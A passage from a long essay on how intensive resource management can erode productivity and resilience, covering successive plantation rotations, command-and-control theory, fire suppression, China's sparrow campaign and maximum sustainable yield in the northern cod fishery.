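After six years, trees on the double-slash plots each held 21% more wood than trees on the stripped plots. None of the differences between treatments was statistically significant, but the trial could only have detected differences in tree volume of about 25% or more. It could easily have missed an effect the size of the 10% decline that Evans cites. The researchers also weeded and fertilised every plot, which would have reduced any differences. And the double-slash plots happened to have the most organic carbon in their soil before the trial began.

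The differences between blocks are more informative. He and colleagues estimated how tall the dominant trees would be at age 20 in each crop. In three blocks, this height barely changed on average between the first crop and the second. In the fourth, which had poorer soil, it fell from 18.6 to 17.0 metres. The researchers left that block out of their main comparison because it was so different, but a decline on poor soil is what we would expect from the nutrient sums.

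Recent work has turned to processes in the soil. Long, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Microbial genomic strategies control the soil iron-phosphorus nexus in successive rotations*, start from the view that repeated crops worsen a phosphorus shortage. They sampled four rotation stages to find out how iron minerals and microbes control how much phosphorus is available to trees. *The Growth and Physiological Metabolic Responses of Cunninghamia lanceolata Saplings* (2026) instead gives acid soil and low available nitrogen as the most prominent problems. Both could be right, since different sites may lack different nutrients.

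### Burning, erosion and weeds

Usutu's pines kept growing while South Australia's pines and China's firs declined. The clearest difference is how the ground was treated between crops. In many forests, particularly tropical ones, trees get much of their food from the thin surface layer of litter, fine roots and decaying matter. Burning or carting off this layer removes nutrients that the next crop would have used.

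Removing litter and undergrowth also exposes the soil to rain. Evans cites measurements under a fast-growing tropical tree, *Paraserianthes falcataria*, where erosion was 0.8 tonnes per hectare a year with litter and undergrowth intact and 79.8 tonnes without them. The tree canopy was present in both cases, so a satellite image or a count of trees would not have shown the difference. Fertiliser can replace lost nutrients, but topsoil may take far longer than a rotation to form again.

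Whole-tree removal has a less dramatic effect. *Effect of harvest intensity on soil carbon and nutrients across global forests* pools 2,207 observations from 51 studies. Removing whole trees rather than only stems reduced the carbon and nitrogen held in the forest floor, but not in the mineral soil below. Phosphorus concentrations fell in both layers. Someone who sampled only the mineral soil could therefore miss the loss of nitrogen.

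Weeds can reduce a crop's growth even if the soil is as fertile as before. Evans found that all the main cases of decline involved worse weed problems, especially with grasses and bamboo. Felling helps weeds by letting in light and exposing soil where seeds may have been accumulating for years.

*Effect of Maintained Early Silvicultural Treatments over Two Rotations and Climate Change* (2026) suggests how much weeds matter. In this Chilean experiment, researchers grew two successive crops of radiata pine on sandy volcanic soil, using the same combinations of soil preparation, fertiliser and weed control each time. At age three, the first crop averaged 6.58 cubic metres per hectare and the second only 1.16. In the second crop, plots weeded only before planting had 0.29 cubic metres per hectare, with 39% of the trees alive, while plots weeded for two more years had 2.02, with 86% alive.

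Neither the fuller fertiliser mix nor deeper soil preparation significantly improved growth in that second crop, which counts against a simple nutrient shortage as the cause. Even the well-weeded plots had less than a third of the first crop's average volume, but rainfall during establishment was 33% lower for the second crop, so drought probably explains much of the gap. The comparison also covers only three years, and young trees that start badly can catch up later.

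Soil organisms are another possible cause. Bose et al. (2023) argue that replanting the same or closely related trees on short rotations can let harmful microbes build up around the roots. Growing one species repeatedly would then do harm even where crews had looked after the organic matter, and anyone who measured only growth could mistake that harm for exhausted soil.

### How better trees can hide poorer soil

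Foresters often replant with improved trees, so differences between successive crops reflect the trees as well as the land. According to the FAO chapter, breeding has raised radiata pine's productivity by 1 to 1.3% a year. At 1%, the gain compounds to 35% over thirty years. If the soil lost a quarter of its productive capacity over the same period, the new crop would still be slightly larger than the old one (1.35 × 0.75 ≈ 1.01).

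Turner and Lambert (2013), in *Inter-rotational Management and Productivity of Radiata Pine*, tried to estimate such a hidden loss in Australian plantations. They assumed that breeding and better management had each added 9% to the second crop's growth and that the environment had added 3%. This gave a prediction of 14.6 cubic metres per hectare a year, but they measured only 12.2. Removing the assumed gains from the prediction puts the first crop at about 12. The two crops therefore looked almost equal, even though the second grew about a sixth less than predicted.

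The shortfall depends on those assumptions, and would be about 10% if breeding and management had each added 5% instead. Calcium, potassium and magnesium in soil samples declined between rotations, which supports the idea that something was lost. At Lidsdale, a poor site in New South Wales, Turner and Lambert's equation, fitted to first-crop data, links each 10 kilograms of exchangeable potassium per hectare to about 1.1 cubic metres of growth a year. They caution that a change in soil and a change in growth on the same site need not be related.

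Fertiliser can hide a loss in the same way, or repair it. Turner and Lambert (2014), in *Analysis of long term productivity and productive capacity of a radiata pine*, returned to infertile plots that researchers had measured in 1961. With little fertiliser, the second crop grew 5–8% less than the first. With plenty of phosphate, it grew over 30% more, and some of the benefit carried over to the third crop.

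At Jari, soil researchers described land that earlier crops had left "greatly impoverished", while a review of growth data found that yields rose from one rotation to the next because of breeding and better silviculture. The wood supply may be safe for as long as those improvements continue, but rising yields are not evidence that the soil could support the original trees as well as it once did.

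### Which sites get studied

Evans's warning about a bias towards problem sites applies to all these comparisons. Even in Saxony, where the alarm began, the fall of two quality classes affected only 8% of spruce plantations. Evans also lists many results that are less worrying, including second crops in the Netherlands that generally grew 30% faster than the first. In New Zealand's Nelson region, second crops of radiata pine grew worse on the ridges and better on the lower slopes, so a researcher could have reported either decline or improvement depending on where the plots were.

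Evans also reasons that managers of the vast area without records can't be seeing obvious declines, because they would have reported them. This is weaker evidence than his plots, since a manager without records from earlier rotations could easily miss a 10% loss, especially if the newer trees were bred to grow faster.

*Growth and yield as an indication of sustainable forest management* (2002) finds that, with several pine species, foresters noticed a decline, ran experiments to find the cause, and then changed their methods. Many of the best-documented declines are therefore ones that foresters later corrected, and companies that never compare their crops don't appear in the record. The review also notes that little comparable data existed for fast-growing eucalypts.

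### Eucalypts after several harvests

Satellite images have since filled part of that gap. McMahon and Jackson (2019), in *Management intensification maintains wood production over multiple harvests in tropical Eucalyptus plantations*, used images of southeastern Brazil from 1984 to 2016 to study a whole region instead of only the places where someone had reported a problem. They tracked an index of the near-infrared light that leaves reflect, detected when each stand was felled, and estimated how much wood it held from company measurements of about 700 stands.

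More than 3,500 stands had completed three rotations, with estimated volumes averaging 262, 228 and then 247 cubic metres per hectare. The third crop was 6% smaller than the first, but companies had shortened the rotation by an average of 15%, so annual growth was roughly 11% higher (0.94 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.11). Wild vegetation near the plantations became greener over the same period, which suggests that changes in the environment helped as well.

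These results are evidence against a regional collapse, with some reservations. Many stands had carried earlier crops before the satellite record began, so the "first" rotation was not always the first on that land. Companies also added fertiliser and lime and planted selected clones. McMahon and Jackson expect wood production to keep depending on such inputs.

Results from southern China are less reassuring. *Intensive management and declines in soil nutrients* compares eucalypt plantations in their first to sixth rotations and finds that soil nutrients, undergrowth diversity and tree growth all declined. The study uses a *chronosequence*, meaning that the researchers measured different stands at about the same time and treated them as stages in the life of a single stand. This method saves decades of waiting, but if the oldest plantations started on worse land, it would show a decline that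 never took place.

*Vertical differentiation of soil properties and microbial communities in long-term Eucalyptus grandis*, a 2026 study, also compares stands of different ages. Available phosphorus and organic carbon were highest under the first crop and then fell, so planting trees seems to have improved the soil before later crops depleted it. Total potassium kept rising through the third crop. The researchers suspect leftover fertiliser, although natural differences between the plots could also have contributed. A company that tested only for potassium would have concluded that its soil was getting richer.

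## Why does removing variation make a productive system fragile?

When each harvest removes nutrients from the soil, wood yields fall from one crop to the next, and foresters can measure the decline. Germany's spruce, by contrast, grew well until drought and beetles killed it, so foresters had no such warning. Holling and Meffe (1996) offered a general explanation for sudden failures like this in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*. They argued that managers who hold an ecosystem steady get a reliable output for a while but leave the system less able to absorb a shock.

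### How control leads to more control

Holling and Meffe use "command and control" to mean managing nature from the top down and answering each surprise with more control. Their argument has five steps:

1. Managers suppress some natural variation that gets in the way of production, such as fires or insect outbreaks.
2. Output becomes steadier, so the policy looks like a success.
3. Businesses and households invest on the assumption that it will stay steady. They build pulp mills, expand farms or put up suburbs.
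4. Meanwhile the ecosystem loses resilience. The agency in charge may not notice, because after its early success it cuts research and monitoring and concentrates on controlling things more efficiently.
5. A shock arrives that the system would once have absorbed. The people who now depend on the output demand subsidies and more control, and the cycle starts again.

Holling (1981) had earlier described two examples, forest fires and the spruce budworm, an insect whose caterpillars strip the needles from balsam fir. Managers reduced both in the short term, but Holling concluded that they had left the forests open to fires and outbreaks more extensive and costly than any before.

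Holling and Meffe propose a "Golden Rule": managers should "retain critical types and ranges of natural variation". They accept that control has brought people great benefits, and they don't want every flood and fire left alone. Managers still have the hard job of working out which variation is critical. Holling and Meffe also doubt that stricter regulation would help, since it would add more control. They prefer incentives that reward flexible agencies and self-reliant industries.

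### Cox's four paths

In *The Pathology of Command and Control*, Cox (2016) combined this argument with Scott's and the anthropologist James Acheson's. He diagrammed the resulting causes and effects and sorted them into four paths.

The *enabling path* is the set of conditions that make heavy control likely: a complicated and poorly understood system, a strong central authority, local people with little power to object, and professionals whose careers benefit from a particular remedy. Scott adds another condition, unquestioning faith in large-scale planning. Together these conditions lead to a technical fix that reduces the system to one or two outputs an agency can measure and increase.

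In the *panacea path*, managers apply the same fix everywhere and it suits some places badly. In Bali, for example, specialists introduced Green Revolution farming methods that clashed with the pest control local irrigation groups already practised. In the *suppression path*, a fix removes something the output depends on, as when foresters clear away dead wood. Holling and Meffe concentrate on this path and say little about panaceas.

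On the *lock-in path*, managers treat the symptoms of the damage because they have already paid for the machinery and other people's incomes depend on the output. The nest boxes in Germany's spruce plantations were one such remedy.

Cox doubts that handing control to companies or local communities would solve the problem. A timber company can simplify a forest as readily as a state can, and groups of farmers and fishers also choose technical fixes that don't address the cause. Removing control altogether would risk overuse of the resource.

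The diagram makes the theory easier to test but doesn't test it. Cox built it from three works written to explain failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often heavy control succeeds. He also acknowledges the opposing argument that managing for a single goal can protect the other parts of the system that the goal depends on.

The least obvious step is how steadying a system makes it less resilient. Modellers have proposed several mechanisms, and they don't all apply to the same systems.

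### Steadier years and longer slumps

*Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* (Carpenter, Brock and colleagues, 2015) tested the idea in models of a lake, a fishery and a cattle range. In each, the researchers compared an ordinary manager with one who tries to smooth out fluctuations over a few years.

The lake model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, which receives phosphorus, a plant nutrient. If less than 1.47 grams per square metre enters each year, the water stays clear. At 1.47 to 1.84 grams, phosphorus cycles between the water and the mud on the lake bed. Above 1.84 grams, it moves into the water permanently, and algae turn the lake murky.

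Suppose the phosphorus comes from a sewage plant whose operator can release slightly more or less to offset recent swings. In the model, this reduces fluctuations in the water that last less than about six years but increases longer ones. The lake then spends less time in the clear state and leaves it at a lower phosphorus load, so the range of safe loads is smaller.

In simple control systems, where effects are proportional to their causes, reducing variation at one timescale increases it at another. Engineers call this the waterbed effect. They have proved a law of this kind for these systems, but ecologists have no equally complete theory for lakes or fisheries.

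A numerical example shows why slow swings are more dangerous than fast ones. Suppose two fish stocks fluctuate around the same average, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10%. In the choppy stock, each year is independent of the one before, while in the smooth stock, good and bad years tend to persist, with a correlation of 0.8 from one year to the next. The smooth stock looks safer to anyone comparing this year with last year, because its typical yearly change is about 6%, compared with 14% for the choppy stock.

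Slumps last longer in the smooth stock than in the choppy one. The four-year average has a standard deviation of 8.8% in the smooth stock and 5% in the choppy one. If a stock collapses when its four-year average falls 15% below normal, and the fluctuations follow a bell curve, the chance of collapse in any given four years is about 1 in 23 for the smooth stock and 1 in 740 for the choppy one.

Carpenter and colleagues found the same pattern in their fishery model. When the manager kept the total catch steady, the fish population collapsed at a lower level of fishing effort than it did without smoothing. Slower swings were part of the reason, but smoothing also raised the average catch slightly.

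On the cattle range, grass competes with woody plants. Managers can steady the supply of grass by burning, cutting or poisoning the woody plants, but in the model it then took fewer cattle to make the grass collapse, and woody plants took over completely. When the manager instead reduced the slow swings and accepted more variation from year to year, grass stayed plentiful at all the cattle numbers modelled.

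Smoothing also deprives managers of information. Fluctuations often grow as a system nears a threshold, so a manager who keeps suppressing them may remove the warning. Smoothing also gives managers fewer chances to see how the system behaves under different conditions.

These results are good evidence that damping *can* shrink the safe range, but weaker evidence that it usually does so in the field, because all three models have a built-in threshold and a system without one can't collapse in this way. Carpenter and colleagues describe their results as coming from a limited family of models. *Should I stay or should I go?*, which models people foraging in two habitats, also finds a trade-off between lower variance and a wide safe range, but because it is another model, it adds little evidence about real ecosystems.

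### Designs that fail under unexpected shocks

A system can also become fragile because someone has designed it too closely around the shocks they expect. In the late 1990s, the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle named this "highly optimised tolerance". Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, illustrated it with a toy forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares. Each square either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square, and if there is a tree there, the fire burns every tree connected to it. The yield is the share of the grid that still has trees afterwards:

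yield = share of squares planted − average share burnt

If a forester plants squares at random, denser planting raises the yield only up to a point. Beyond that, most of the trees form one connected mass, and a single spark can burn nearly all of them. A forester who knows where sparks tend to land can get a much higher yield by leaving lines of empty squares as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle got yields above 90% with a program that added one tree at a time, always in the square that most improved the expected yield.

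The best design puts most of its firebreaks where sparks are common and leaves large unbroken blocks where they are rare. A simpler invented example shows what that costs. Take a strip of forest of 100 hectares, half of it in the west and half in the east. Nine sparks in ten land in the west. The owner can afford enough firebreaks for eight blocks, and a spark burns the whole block it lands in. These are the average losses per fire:

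| Where sparks land | 6 blocks in west, 2 in east | 4 blocks in each half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% west (as expected) | 10.0 ha | 12.5 ha |
| Equal in both halves | 16.7 ha | 12.5 ha |
| 90% east | 23.3 ha | 12.5 ha |

A layout of six blocks in the west and two in the east is best for the expected pattern of sparks. It loses 2.5 fewer hectares per fire than equal blocks would, but almost 11 more if the pattern reverses. An owner who looks only at past fires will still choose this layout, and it will be the right choice until the pattern changes.

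Carlson and Doyle's forest is also sensitive to small mistakes. One tree growing in a firebreak can let fire spread to the next block, whereas one extra tree in a randomly planted forest hardly matters. Carlson and Doyle suggest planting a little below the density that gives the highest yield, so that the forest can tolerate errors and more than one spark at a time.

They call the model "at best remotely connected with forest management". In *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance*, Moritz, Morais and colleagues (2005) later found that a model of this type matched both historical fire records and a detailed fire simulation in how often fires of different sizes occur. Fire sizes roughly follow a *power law*, in which huge fires are rare but far more common than a bell curve would predict.

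That is modest support, since other processes can also produce power laws. *Re-inventing Willis* makes the sharper criticism that the derivation gets a power law for the sizes of failures only after assuming other power laws. Losing this evidence would probably not bother Carlson and Doyle much, since they had already called the power law the least important feature of their designed systems. The fragility in the table above comes from putting the firebreaks in the wrong place, so it doesn't depend on the power law.

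### Diversity as insurance

Mixing species is the standard advice for making plantations less fragile. Its statistical basis is the same as for spreading savings across several investments. Suppose each of several tree species grows 10 cubic metres per hectare a year on average, with a standard deviation of 3. If *n* species share the land equally and don't affect one another, the variance of total growth (the square of its standard deviation) is:

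variance = 3² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between any two species. At 0, their good and bad years are unrelated. At 1, they always rise and fall together, and mixing does nothing. This gives the following standard deviations, in cubic metres:

| Number of species | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
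| 10 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

Adding more species soon stops helping unless they respond very differently to the weather. A forester would do better to choose two species with different weaknesses than ten that all suffer in a dry summer. The correlation between the species' responses, ρ, may also rise when the protection matters most. Germany's drought damaged beech and oak along with spruce, so an estimate of ρ from ordinary years would have made a mixture look safer than it was.

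Insurance against pests works differently, because many pests attack only certain species. Suppose each species has a 2% chance each year of being wiped out by a pest. A forest of one species then has a 2% chance of losing everything. If the forest is split evenly between two species and their pests are unrelated, the chance of losing both in the same year is only 0.04%, but the chance of losing one is about 4%. The mixed forest will therefore have more pest disasters, but nearly all of them will be half as large. Whether that's an improvement depends on how much worse it is to lose everything at once.

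Mixing species to protect a forest can substantially reduce its timber growth. At the growth rates in Germany's latest inventory, an equal mix of spruce and beech would average about 10.9 cubic metres per hectare a year, 17% less than spruce alone. That assumes the two species grow as well together as they do apart. The mixture might do better if they use light and water in different ways, or worse if one shades out the other.

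Planting experiments can settle whether mixtures do better than single species by growing each species alone and in mixtures on the same ground. The useful comparison is with the best single species, because a timber company would otherwise plant that one, and the average species is much easier to beat. The experiment also has to run through some bad years. A young plot that has never been through a drought or a serious pest outbreak can show whether mixtures grow faster, but it provides little evidence about whether they reduce losses in bad years. Existing mixed forests are a poor substitute because foresters chose where to plant them, and the site itself affects growth.

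Diversity may also affect how much people can safely harvest. *Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space* presents a model in which light harvesting is sustainable from any starting state. When the ecosystem's functioning depends on its biodiversity, whether light harvesting is sustainable can depend on the starting state, and fewer combinations of productivity and harvesting can last. This is again theoretical, but it suggests that a safe harvest calculated without the effects of species loss will be too high.

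Diversity can make output steadier without suppressing variation, so recommending it is consistent with Carpenter and colleagues' finding that steadiness can be dangerous. In a mixed forest, one species can do well while another does badly, which steadies the total without the forester having to suppress anything. The sewage operator, however, keeps the water steady by counteracting each swing, which changes the swings that follow.

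### Putting out every fire

Firefighting is the best-known case of people suppressing a natural disturbance on a large scale. It works very well if success means the number of fires stopped. In the United States, crews contain 97–99% of wildfires before they reach 121 hectares. But the largest 1% of fires account for 98% of the area burned.

The usual explanation is that fuel builds up. A mild fire burns dead wood and undergrowth along the ground. If crews put it out, that material stays and more accumulates, so the next fire burns hotter and is harder to stop. Foresters call this the fire suppression paradox. It closely matches the three-part test, because crews meet their target of stopping fires but remove the mild fires that used to clear the fuel, and future firefighting depends on that clearing.

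*Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) describes a further effect, the "suppression bias", that does not depend on a build-up of fuel. Crews can easily put out mild fires but can do little about extreme ones, so the fires that still burn are mostly extreme.

In a hypothetical year, lightning starts 90 mild fires and 10 extreme ones. Crews stop 80 of the mild fires and 2 of the extreme ones, leaving 10 mild and 8 extreme. The extreme share rises from 10% to 44%, even though the forest has not changed and there are two fewer extreme fires than there would have been without the crews.

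This bias is hard to measure in the field because firefighting is so widespread that almost no landscape can serve as a comparison, so Kreider and colleagues used a simulation. They started 1,000 fires on randomly chosen days, each with its own wind and moisture, and let each one spread under five policies, from no suppression to the most that crews can manage. They repeated this 40 times at each of 25 levels of dryness, for a total of five million simulated fires, then did the same for 25 levels of fuel.

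Under maximum suppression, the average share of each fire that burned at high severity was more than double the share without suppression. Average severity rose by 0.21 on a scale from 0 (unburned) to 3. Without suppression, the same increase would take either about 102 years of fuel build-up or about 102 years of drying from climate change at the assumed rate. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the area burned under maximum suppression, compared with 4% without suppression.

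The burned area also grew faster as the climate dried:

| | No suppression | Maximum suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in burned area as the climate dries | 1.8% a year | 5.0% a year |
| Time to double | 39 years | 14 years |
| Growth in burned area as fuel builds up | 0.7% a year | 3.7% a year |
| Time to double | 94 years | 19 years |

These growth rates start from different levels, because heavy suppression still reduces the total area burned. The bias therefore shows only that firefighting changes which fires people experience, and that the remaining damage may rise surprisingly quickly. The claim that suppression makes future fires worse than they would otherwise have been depends on the fuel effect.

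Kreider and colleagues deliberately left that effect out of their simulation. Earlier fires don't affect later ones, so putting out one fire doesn't leave more fuel for the next. They think this makes their estimate of the total harm conservative. They also took their rate of fuel build-up, 0.036 tonnes per hectare a year for one class of dead wood, from another model rather than from weighing wood in forests. The comparison with a century of fuel build-up therefore depends on the accuracy of that rate. A faster build-up would make fuel matter more relative to the bias.

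Some observations support the simulation. Protected areas, where crews generally suppress fewer fires, tend to have less severe fires with more varied effects. This is suggestive, but protected areas may differ from other land in other ways that affect fire. The simulation also reproduces the lopsided distribution of fire sizes in the United States.

Another simulation, in *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, found more favourable results for firefighting in Mediterranean landscapes. Strong active suppression cut the area burned by up to about 89%, and worked almost as well in a worse climate. Large fires also accounted for a smaller share of the area burned. A weaker strategy cut the area burned by only about 10%. Firefighting clearly can protect land for a time, and the two simulations probably differ partly because they make different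 assumptions about how well crews cope with large fires.

Applied to fire, Holling and Meffe's rule would mean letting mild fires burn and saving the greatest effort for fierce ones. Kreider and colleagues tested such a policy and found that it reduced the share of each fire that burned at high severity by 15–17% compared with no suppression. But crews can't stop the fiercest fires under any policy, people expect firefighters to put out fires near their homes, and more small fires mean more days of light smoke. Hotter, drier weather also reduces the number of fires that crews can safely leave alone. Managers can get some of the benefit of mild wildfires by deliberately lighting fires in mild weather.

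### China's sparrow campaign

Firefighters try to suppress a disturbance directly, but in 1958 China's government accidentally encouraged one by removing a bird that had kept insects in check.

After farmers complained that sparrows ate grain, Mao Zedong included the birds in the Four Pests Campaign, which aimed to wipe out sparrows, flies, mosquitoes and rats. Adult sparrows do eat grain, particularly in winter, but in spring and summer insects can make up 70–80% of what their chicks eat. The biologist Zhu Xi warned of this before the killing began, citing the Prussian king Frederick the Great, who tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to import new birds.

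The campaign went ahead. Crowds destroyed nests and banged pots to keep the birds in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. By common estimates, the crowds killed about two billion sparrows in two years. Reports of insect outbreaks followed in 1959, as did the worst famine in recorded history, which killed between 16.5 and 45 million people.

Historians have long suspected a connection, and Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure it in *Campaigning for Extinction*. Nobody had counted sparrows in the 1950s, so they used modern bird sightings and data on climate and soil to estimate how well each county suited sparrows. They reasoned that counties with better habitat had more sparrows to lose. For harvests, they used county histories published in the 1990s, which are probably more honest than the official figures of the time.

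Their averages show the basic comparison between counties in the upper and lower halves of the sparrow ranking:

| Average per county | 1954–57 | 1958–61 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice, less suitable for sparrows (thousand tonnes) | 60.4 | 52.8 | −13% |
| Rice, more suitable | 55.8 | 41.5 | −26% |
| Wheat, less suitable (thousand tonnes) | 9.0 | 7.7 | −15% |
| Wheat, more suitable | 14.7 | 12.2 | −17% |
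| Deaths per 1,000 people a year, less suitable | 11.8 | 17.9 | +6.1 |
| Deaths per 1,000 people a year, more suitable | 12.3 | 21.2 | +8.9 |

Conditions got worse everywhere, but more so where there had probably been more sparrows. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between counties, such as how well the land suited each crop, a county one standard deviation higher on the sparrow scale had a 5.3% larger drop in rice and an 8.7% larger drop in wheat. They calculate that killing the sparrows caused nearly two million deaths and about a fifth of the national fall in crop yields.

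Even if that estimate is right, most of the famine deaths had other causes, since two million is between 4% and 12% of the total. The campaign was part of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's drive to collectivise farms and industrialise quickly, which disrupted farming in many other ways. The state also took grain from the countryside under rigid quotas, and it raised them more in the counties that suited sparrows, apparently because officials expected bigger harvests there.

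The main doubt about the estimate is whether something else hit the same counties harder than others from 1958 onwards. Frank and colleagues checked several candidates, including steel production, livestock losses and the use of farm machinery, and report that none explains the pattern. But they have no county records of insects, so the crucial link from fewer sparrows to more pests rests on eyewitness reports and on which crops suffered.

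Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to these insects, increased more in the counties that suited sparrows, which fits the pest explanation. However, sweet potatoes were also exempt from the grain quotas, so farmers in counties with rising quotas had another reason to plant them. The study is a working paper, and I expect other economists to raise this alternative explanation.

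The campaign meets only part of the three-part test. Officials met their target for killing sparrows and damaged a process the harvest depended on, but the killing never brought the larger harvest they wanted. They had assumed that eating grain was the sparrows' only effect on the crop.

In March 1960, after scientists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences sent him a report on what sparrows eat, Mao ordered the killing to stop, and bedbugs replaced sparrows on the list of pests. By then the birds had almost vanished from China, and the government reportedly imported 250,000 from the Soviet Union, although Frank and colleagues found this difficult to confirm. Rice and wheat yields gradually returned to their earlier levels. The return of the sparrows may have helped, but the government was abandoning the Great Leap Forward at about the same time.

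## What did managing fisheries for maximum yield show?

Fisheries managers can't count fish in the sea the way foresters count trees, so they use models to estimate how many there are and how much a fleet can take. The best-known product of these models is *maximum sustainable yield* (MSY), the largest catch that the model predicts a fleet could take every year without shrinking the stock. According to Tsikliras and Froese (2019), the idea is about a hundred years old, and the great majority of regional fishery bodies have adopted it.

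### Where the maximum comes from

The usual derivation assumes *logistic growth*. If B is the weight of fish in the stock and K is the most that the water can support, then each year:

growth = r·B·(1 − B/K)

Here r is the growth rate of a small stock with plenty of food. A very small stock adds little weight because few fish are breeding, and a full stock adds none because the new fish only replace those that die. Growth peaks halfway between, at B = K/2, where it equals the MSY, r × K/2 × 1/2, or rK/4.

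Suppose r is 0.4 and K is 1,000 kilotonnes (a kilotonne is a thousand tonnes). MSY is then 100 kilotonnes a year, from a stock of 500. Managers set a fixed quota of 100, and then a bad year cuts the stock to 450. Growth falls to 0.4 × 450 × 0.55 = 99. The fleet still takes 100, so the next year begins with 449 and growth is lower again. If the managers instead let the fleet take 20% of whatever is there, the catch drops to 90 and the stock recovers:

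| Years after the bad year | Stock with fixed quota of 100 | Stock with 20% harvest rate | Catch with 20% harvest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 450 | 90 |
| 10 | 438 | 494 | 99 |
| 20 | 418 | 499 | 100 |
| 30 | 380 | 500 | 100 |
| 40 | 282 | 500 | 100 |
| 47 | 18 | 500 | 100 |

After twenty years, the fixed quota has reduced the stock by only 7%, much less than the usual error in a fish survey. Most of the loss comes in the last ten years. Both policies aim at the same maximum, so the danger here comes from fixing the tonnage.

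### What the equation leaves out

The FAO says models of this kind treat the population as a "black box", in which a given amount of fishing always leads to the same yield in the end. B is a weight, so the equation does not distinguish a few large old fish from many small young ones. r and K stay constant even if the prey disappears or predators multiply. The equation also treats all the fish as one breeding population.

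That last assumption can lead to overfishing. Suppose the 1,000 kilotonnes in the example are two spawning groups of 500 each, one with r = 0.6 and the other with r = 0.2. The average is still 0.4, so managers choose the same 20% harvest rate. The slow-growing group can't replace a 20% loss at any size, so it dwindles to nothing. The fast-growing group settles at 333 kilotonnes and yields 67 a year, a third less than the managers expected.

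Larkin (1977), in *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield*, brought together objections like these. He argued that aiming for the exact maximum puts stocks at too much risk and ignores other species, the cost of fishing, and differences in productivity from place to place. These objections do not apply to sustainability as a goal. Gulland and Boerema, in *Scientific Advice on Catch Levels*, also found sustainable yield an inadequate guide where the biology is complicated. They defined several alternatives, including the catch that corresponds to a chosen harvest rate.

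### The collapse of northern cod

Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland and once supported one of the world's largest fisheries. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, fell through the 1970s, recovered briefly in the 1980s and then collapsed. Canada declared a moratorium in 1992, and the spawning stock reached its lowest point in 1995.

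The 1968 peak came before Canada extended its control to 200 nautical miles from the coast in 1977, so the early decline was closer to the overuse of an open fishing ground. By the 1980s Canada was setting quotas, and its official policy, known as F₀.₁, was more cautious than MSY. It limited fishing to the rate at which a little more fishing would add only a tenth as much to the catch as it would in an unfished stock.

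The rule depended on knowing how many cod there were. In early 1989, using better statistical methods and more years of data, government scientists concluded that they had underestimated how many fish the fleet was killing. The stock had stopped growing, and the previous quota of 266 kilotonnes was too high. The government then lowered the quota in steps until the moratorium.

*Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse* (Walters and Maguire, 1996) describes two ways such errors lead to overfishing. Optimistic estimates of the present stock lead to quotas that are too high. Optimistic long-term forecasts encourage people to build too much fishing capacity. Holling and Meffe make the same point about businesses investing as if output will stay steady.

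Catch rates from commercial boats are one suspected source of the error. Crews look for where fish gather, and their equipment keeps improving, so catches per trip can stay high while the stock shrinks. However, *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* cautions that researchers had not checked all the supposed lessons of the cod collapse against the data.

Scientists also disagree about how much of the collapse was due to fishing. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996) attributes the decline to rising fishing mortality. It finds that the remaining cod could still produce plenty of young, so the stocks had not lost their capacity to recover. *Why do fish stocks collapse?* (Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman, 1997) finds that in six Canadian cod stocks, young fish died at high rates when adults did. This would make sense if crews were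 throwing dead small cod overboard without reporting them.

Fisheries and Oceans Canada's current model attributes more of the cod deaths to natural causes. Its estimate of natural mortality among cod aged five and over rises from below 0.4 (about a third of the fish dying each year) to a peak of 2.5 (about 92%) around 1992–94. The water was extremely cold, and capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, collapsed in 1991.

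But "natural" deaths in such a model are simply deaths not attributed to fishing. The model includes an allowance for unreported catches, but if that allowance is too small, the remaining unreported catches will count as natural deaths. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, had already questioned a similar finding, which assumed that survey errors for different ages of fish were independent. A survey that happens upon a dense shoal may overcount several ages at once. Natural mortality probably did rise, but the size of the peak is much less certain.

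### Is northern cod healthy again?

Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 after changing its definition of a badly depleted stock. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) used a new model that went back to 1954 and set the upper limit of the "Critical Zone" at 40% of the spawning stock that would produce MSY. The department says the previous limit was roughly 40% higher. Estimates of the number of cod since 1983 hardly changed, but under the new limit the stock had been out of the Critical Zone since 2016.

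According to the same assessment, capelin were at about 10% of their old abundance, and the cod stock was more likely to shrink than grow over the next three years, even with no fishing. SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent* reports that the quota has nevertheless risen from 18,000 tonnes in 2024 to 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026.

The 2026 assessment estimated the northern cod spawning stock at 542 kilotonnes, 60% more than two years earlier. It gave the stock a 70% chance of being in the "Healthy Zone", which begins at 80% of the stock that would produce maximum sustainable yield (MSY). Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) justifies the larger quota by the stock's healthy status, its first since the moratorium. The fishing union FFAW-Unifor (2026) welcomed the assessment and said its members had been reporting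 signs of recovery for years.

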